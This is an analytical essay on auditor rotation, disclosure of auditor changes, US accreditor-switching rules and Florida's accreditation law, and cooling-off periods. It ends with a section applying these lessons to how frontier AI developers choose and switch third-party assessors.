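Congress considered firm rotation after Enron's collapse and asked the Government Accountability Office to study it. The office reported in 2003 that the largest companies had kept the same auditor for an average of 22 years, and that a forced change could raise first-year audit costs by 43% to 128%. It concluded that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent. The cost estimates came from a survey of companies and audit firms, most of which opposed rotation, and they seem high compared with the Italian results.

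The PCAOB revived the proposal in 2011. Most of the hundreds of comments it received were hostile, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring rotation. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB dropped the project soon after the vote.

### Rotation as an occasion to shop

Under the rotation rules in Italy and the EU, the client still picks the next auditor. A company that would not have dared to dismiss a strict auditor therefore gets a regular opportunity to interview several replacements and choose the most accommodating one without attracting suspicion.

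Rotation also makes shopping harder to detect. Suppose 20 of 100 companies would change auditors over ten years without a rotation rule, and three of those 20 would be shopping. An investigator who checked every change would find a shopper in about one case in seven. If all 100 companies had to change, the same three would account for only three in 100 changes. Companies that would otherwise have kept their auditor may also begin to shop.

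The time limit also changes the auditor's incentives by reducing the future profit it can expect from each client. In the earlier invented example, an auditor made $100,000 a year from an established client. At a discount rate of 8%, those future profits are worth $1.25 million if the relationship never has to end. Under a nine-year limit, they are worth about $575,000 when the client has eight years left and nothing in its final year, when it can no longer threaten the auditor with dismissal. But DeAngelo's "collateral", the future profits from other clients that an auditor risks by cheating, also shrinks, to an average of about $313,000 per client if the clients are spread evenly over the nine years. An auditor that previously needed 25 other clients to make honesty worthwhile would now need about 46 with a new client and none with a departing one. This fits the Italian finding that auditors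 were strictest in their last term, but it also suggests that rotation could make them easier to pressure near the start.

The Italian dairy company Parmalat got around the purpose of auditor rotation without breaking the rule. In 1999 it had to replace Grant Thornton as its main auditor and hired Deloitte. But Grant Thornton continued to audit some subsidiaries, including Bonlat, a Cayman Islands company where most of the money later found missing was supposed to be. Parmalat collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America said that a Bonlat account supposedly holding €3.95 billion did not exist.

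### When the client doesn't choose the successor

South Korea has tried mandatory rotation both with and without letting companies choose their next auditor. From 2006 to 2010 it required listed companies to change audit firms after six years but let them choose the new one. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found that auditors worked longer hours and charged more after these forced changes than before the rule. Audit quality, which they judged by how much companies adjusted their reported profits, did not improve significantly.

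Korea's regulator had also long designated auditors for companies it considered likely to manipulate their accounts. Kim and Yi (2009) found that from 1991 to 2000, companies with designated auditors showed significantly fewer signs of manipulation than companies that chose their own, including those that had recently changed auditors voluntarily. The comparison is suggestive, but companies with designated auditors also knew the regulator was watching them, which might have improved their accounts under any auditor.

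After a large accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo, Korea extended designation to ordinary companies. Under a law that took effect in 2018, listed companies and some large private ones choose their auditor for six years, and the regulator then designates one for three. The first 220 companies received designated auditors for 2020. The regulator matches companies and audit firms largely by size, not at random as in Gujarat. A company can't hire its designated auditor for the year after the designation ends, which removes the most obvious reason for that auditor to please it.

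Companies complain that designated auditors charge far more, as one would expect when the client can't switch. Business groups asked for nine years of free choice instead of six, but the regulator kept the six-year period after a review in 2023. Under this system, the designated auditor is free to be strict for three years in every nine. The system may also have some effect in the other six, because the auditor a company chooses knows that a designated one will eventually examine the same accounts.

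American bank supervision provides cleaner evidence of what imposed rotation can reveal. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule that the banks don't control. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings each bank received from the two. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, and banks later failed more often in states with more lenient examiners. The difference between examiners would not have been visible from the ratings alone if each bank had kept one examiner or chosen its own.

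### The duty to report a change of auditor

US securities rules let companies change auditors freely but require them to disclose some of the circumstances. A company must report the change within four business days and state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left. It must also describe any disagreement they had over accounting or the scope of the audit in roughly the previous two years, even if they resolved it. To deter opinion shopping, the rules also require the company to disclose whether it consulted the new auditor beforehand about how to treat a particular transaction. The old auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account.

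The letter matters most because it lets the old auditor, the only other party who knows what happened, contradict the client. The new auditor must also try to question the old one before accepting the work. But a company doesn't have to say why it is changing auditors, and it can avoid reporting a disagreement by switching before the old auditor has taken a firm position.

### "Reasonable cause" for changing accreditor

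American colleges must give the government a satisfactory reason for changing accreditors. New America's *Trump's Accreditation Guidance Sidesteps Core Higher Ed Safeguards* (2025) traces the rule to a Senate investigation published in 1991, which found that for-profit colleges were signing up with two accreditors to keep their federal aid if one found violations. In 1992, Congress required a college changing accreditors to send the Department of Education all the materials on its prior accreditation and show "reasonable cause" for the move.

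Congress left the Department to decide what counts as reasonable, and successive administrations have disagreed.

| Date | What a college must do to change accreditor |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Notify the Department |
| July 2022 | Get approval before applying to a new accreditor, with a full record of its dealings with the old one |
| May 2025 | Send a short certification and proof of its last accreditation; approval is automatic after 30 days |
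| July 2027 | Submit its materials and publicise the change; the Department accepts the reason unless it finds an attempt to evade oversight |

The 2016 announcement required only a notice, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *U.S. Department of Education Issues Three Accreditation Guidance Documents* (2022). Under the stricter 2022 process, the Department of Education also asked whether the college would be joining its new accreditor voluntarily, according to WCET, a higher education group.

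The U.S. Department of Education's *Changes to the Approval Process for Changing Accrediting Agencies* (2025) replaced the previous approval process and allows a wide range of reasons for switching, including a religious mission, new academic programmes, a state law and "any other justifiable desire of the institution". New America objected that the required proof of accreditation might be almost ten years old and omit any current investigation. It also doubted that anyone would examine requests closely, because the responsible office had reportedly shrunk from more than 190 staff to fewer than 30.

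Nearly 6,000 colleges receive federal aid. If 1% of them applied in a year, the office would receive about five applications a month, which 30 people could manage even with other duties. A state university system moving all its campuses at once would be harder to handle in 30 days.

Under the 2025 guidance, a college still can't normally switch accreditors if, in the previous 24 months, it has lost its accreditation or been on probation or under a suspension or show-cause order. The automatic approval doesn't apply to these colleges, though the Department can make exceptions, for instance if the old accreditor applied its standards inconsistently or failed to respect the college's mission. New America's warning that colleges under scrutiny can now shop freely is therefore too broad, but it does apply to a college that expects a sanction and leaves before the accreditor imposes it.

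A new rule will weaken this barrier. Spitalniak (2026) reported in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that the Department issued it in October 2026 without substantive changes to its August draft. A memo by the consultancy Penn Hill Group, *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)* (2026), compares the draft with the current regulations. The draft replaces the fixed 24-month test with a test of whether the college is trying to evade the law or avoid enforcement by the Department or an accreditor. Motive is hard to prove, as the disputes over ACICS's members showed, and a college that has just received a sanction can usually give another reason for moving.

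The draft's treatment of colleges with two accreditors is more worrying. A sanction from one accreditor wouldn't make it unreasonable to have a second, and federal law lets a college with two accreditors choose which one counts for student aid. A college on probation could therefore add an accreditor and later rely on its approval, much as for-profit colleges did before 1992, unless officials concluded that it had added the accreditor for that purpose. A separate law bars colleges from federal aid for 24 months if they lose accreditation for cause or leave an accreditor while under a show-cause or suspension order, but it doesn't cover probation.

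The new rule will usefully require a college to announce a change of accreditor on its website within ten business days and to make reasonable efforts to tell current students and recent graduates. Unlike the securities rules, it doesn't seem to let the old accreditor reply publicly.

### Florida's compulsory switching

In 2022 Florida required its public colleges and universities to change accreditor at the end of each accreditation cycle, typically every five to ten years. Supporters said this would bring "fresh perspectives", the usual argument for rotation. But the law followed inquiries by SACSCOC, the traditional accreditor for the South, into possible political influence at two Florida universities. New America's *Department of Education Puts Colleges on Notice About Accreditor Shopping* (2022) warned that colleges could use the required changes to find more lenient accreditors. The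 law also let colleges sue an accreditor for "retaliatory action", a term it didn't define.

The 2022 federal guidance made it hard for Florida's colleges to comply with a state order to leave their accreditors, because the order was unlikely to count as reasonable cause and made membership in a new accreditor look involuntary. The 2025 guidance removed the conflict by accepting state law as sufficient reason. By then Florida required colleges to change accreditors only once.

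Florida then helped create an accreditor, the Commission for Public Higher Education, which was established in 2025. The commission approved its first institution, Florida Polytechnic University, in October 2026 (Blake, 2026, *Aspiring Accreditor Approves First Institution*). Henderson (2026), in *College Accreditation Rule Finalized*, reports that the public universities of several states, including Georgia, North Carolina and Texas, plan to join. The commission still needs federal recognition, but this is easier to get under the new rule, which no longer requires accreditors to have two years of experience. A rotation law that lets clients choose their next assessor can therefore result in some of them helping to set up their own.

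The older accreditor is now revising its own standards. In *Race to the Bottom Continues with Revised SACSCOC Accreditation Standards*, Rainwater (2026) writes that the changes appear designed to keep the accreditor competitive with the new commission. Florida Polytechnic's president co-chaired the committee that drafted them. In *Accreditation Body Will Soon Vote on Disastrous Proposed Standards*, Rainwater (2026) writes that the third draft, due for a vote on December 7, largely drops measures such as having enough full-time faculty, and replaces faculty's primary responsibility for academic programmes with "input".

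This looks like the catering that Griffin and others found among rating agencies, but the evidence is incomplete. Rainwater was writing for the blog of a professors' association, whose members benefit from rules about full-time faculty. A college can teach well with fewer full-time faculty, and the accreditor also has to adapt to the new federal rule. How often it sanctions weak colleges under the new standards will make it clearer whether it has become more lenient.

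### Why so few colleges moved after 2019

Until 2020, the main accreditors each had a regional territory. A rule the Department issued in 2019 let them work anywhere in the country, which gave colleges many more accreditors to choose from, but few colleges switched. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in 2022 that accreditors were behaving like a cartel, since real rivals would have tried to win each other's members. It cited the head of New England's accreditor, who said the agency had "no interest" in Florida's public colleges if they were joining only because the law forced them to leave another accreditor.

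A strict accreditor acting alone would have had good reason to refuse these clients, even though turning away customers looks odd for a competitive business. New clients are expensive to assess, and these might have left again after one cycle. Florida had also just given them a right to sue their accreditor.

In *Would competition among regional accreditors diminish the quality of American higher education?*, Suskie (2020) predicted that few colleges would change accreditor, for reasons that did not involve collusion. Changing accreditor is slow, hard and expensive, and colleges valued the reputation of the regional accreditors. Colleges with national accreditation, which some people considered less rigorous, regularly applied for regional accreditation even though it took more work. The American insurers that paid for a second, stricter rating behaved similarly. This evidence is less reassuring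 about colleges with no reputation to protect, such as many of those that chose ACICS.

The Department prefers the cartel explanation. Its under secretary, Nicholas Kent, used the word "cartel" when announcing the final rule, according to *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026). The draft rule, *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (U.S. Department of Education, 2026), denies that competition will cause a race to the bottom, although it acknowledges that too few colleges have switched accreditors for anyone to measure the effect. The draft rule relies partly on a study in which restaurants became cleaner after they had to display hygiene grades. But government inspectors awarded those grades, and the restaurants couldn't choose their inspector, so the study supports publishing results more than letting clients choose their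 assessor.

The Department argues more convincingly that officials can withdraw recognition from a bad accreditor without causing chaos if colleges have others to join. An assessor that nobody can replace is indeed hard to punish. But that is a reason to have several competent assessors, and a system can have several while still limiting how clients move between them.

Veterans Education Success thinks more accreditors will mean lower standards, because colleges get the same federal aid whichever accreditor they use. It compares accreditors to the bank regulators that competed for fees before the 2008 financial crisis. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and which Congress later abolished. The comparison supports the worry that letting clients choose their overseer lowers standards, though weak supervision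 was only one of many causes of the crisis.

### Cooling-off periods

Under US rules, an audit firm can't audit a company if a member of its audit team became the company's chief executive or a senior financial officer within about a year of working on the audit. In the EU, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must wait two years before taking a senior job at that company.

Studies disagree about what happens when auditors join a client without a cooling-off period. Menon and Williams (2004) found that American companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director made larger adjustments to their profits, a possible sign of manipulation. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found no such difference between companies that had hired finance executives directly from their auditor and similar companies that had not. Naiker and Sharma (2009) found fewer reported weaknesses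 in financial controls where former partners sat on the board's audit committee. They took this as a sign of expert supervision, which a long cooling-off period would prevent, but a more lenient auditor could also explain it.

Credit rating analysts provide better evidence because researchers can track each analyst's decisions. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before leaving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but not those of the other companies they covered. But Kempf (2020) found that analysts who moved to investment banks had generally been more accurate than their colleagues. The prospect of being hired by an employer that values skill can motivate analysts to do good work, even if it also tempts them to favor that employer.

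The harm in the first study occurred before the analysts changed jobs. A cooling-off period would help mainly by making the future job less attractive while the analyst is still at the agency, so a short one may achieve little if the new employer is willing to wait. Checking the departing analyst's recent work addresses the harm directly, and US law requires rating agencies to do this when an analyst leaves for a company the agency rates.

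### What could work with few AI assessors

Firm rotation is risky when few assessors can do the work. Suppose each assessor has an independent one-in-four chance of a disqualifying conflict with a particular developer. If there are four assessors and the developer must leave its current one, all three others will be disqualified about 2% of the time. If there are only two, the only alternative will be disqualified 25% of the time.

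Mandatory rotation would also use up scarce assessor capacity. If an assessor needs 50% more hours for its first year with a developer, rotating every three years means the same workforce can do about 14% fewer assessments than it could without rotation. With a nine-year limit the loss is about 5%, but most AI assessors have existed for less than nine years. In Italy, audits took about three years to recover from a change of auditor, and a frontier developer may replace its models several times in that period.

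A more promising option is alternation, in which an overseer appoints two assessors to each frontier developer and has them take turns assessing its major models, much as federal and state examiners take turns examining banks. Each assessor would keep most of its knowledge of the developer, and neither could shape every report. If one repeatedly found fewer problems than the other, the overseer would have a reason to look more closely, although the difference could come from the models themselves and there would be few reports to compare. Alternation works only if the developer can't choose the assessors or change their order.

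Rotating lead assessors is easy in an organisation the size of METR, which has a few dozen staff, but harder in a team of five. Rotation would break up friendships between lead assessors and developers' staff, but the organisation would still need access to the next model.

A duty to report switching requires no extra specialists, so it could start immediately. For AI, it should cover more than a change of assessor, because developers can more easily narrow an assessment or let an agreement lapse. A developer would tell the overseer which assessors it had approached, which assessments it had ended early and what it had removed from the scope. The assessor would send its own account, which no confidentiality agreement could prevent. The public version could leave out technical secrets.

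Limits on switching are feasible too, as long as a developer can still leave an incompetent or careless assessor. An overseer could require appointments to last for several models and let the developer leave early only with permission. The departing assessor would finish its report or hand over its notes. It would be reasonable to give the overseer 30 days to answer a request, but a missed deadline should not count as approval, because an understaffed office would then approve requests it had no time to read. If a developer suspected a leak, it could suspend the assessor's access at once while a government institute took over.

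Cooling-off periods have to be narrow because the field is so small. A general ban on moving between assessors and developers might discourage young researchers from becoming assessors. A one-year ban that only stops people from joining a developer whose assessment they led would affect far fewer people. California dropped a similar 12-month ban from AB 1405. Even without a ban, an overseer could require assessors to report job talks with a client as soon as they begin, take the person involved off the work, and have someone else recheck that person's recent judgments about the client.
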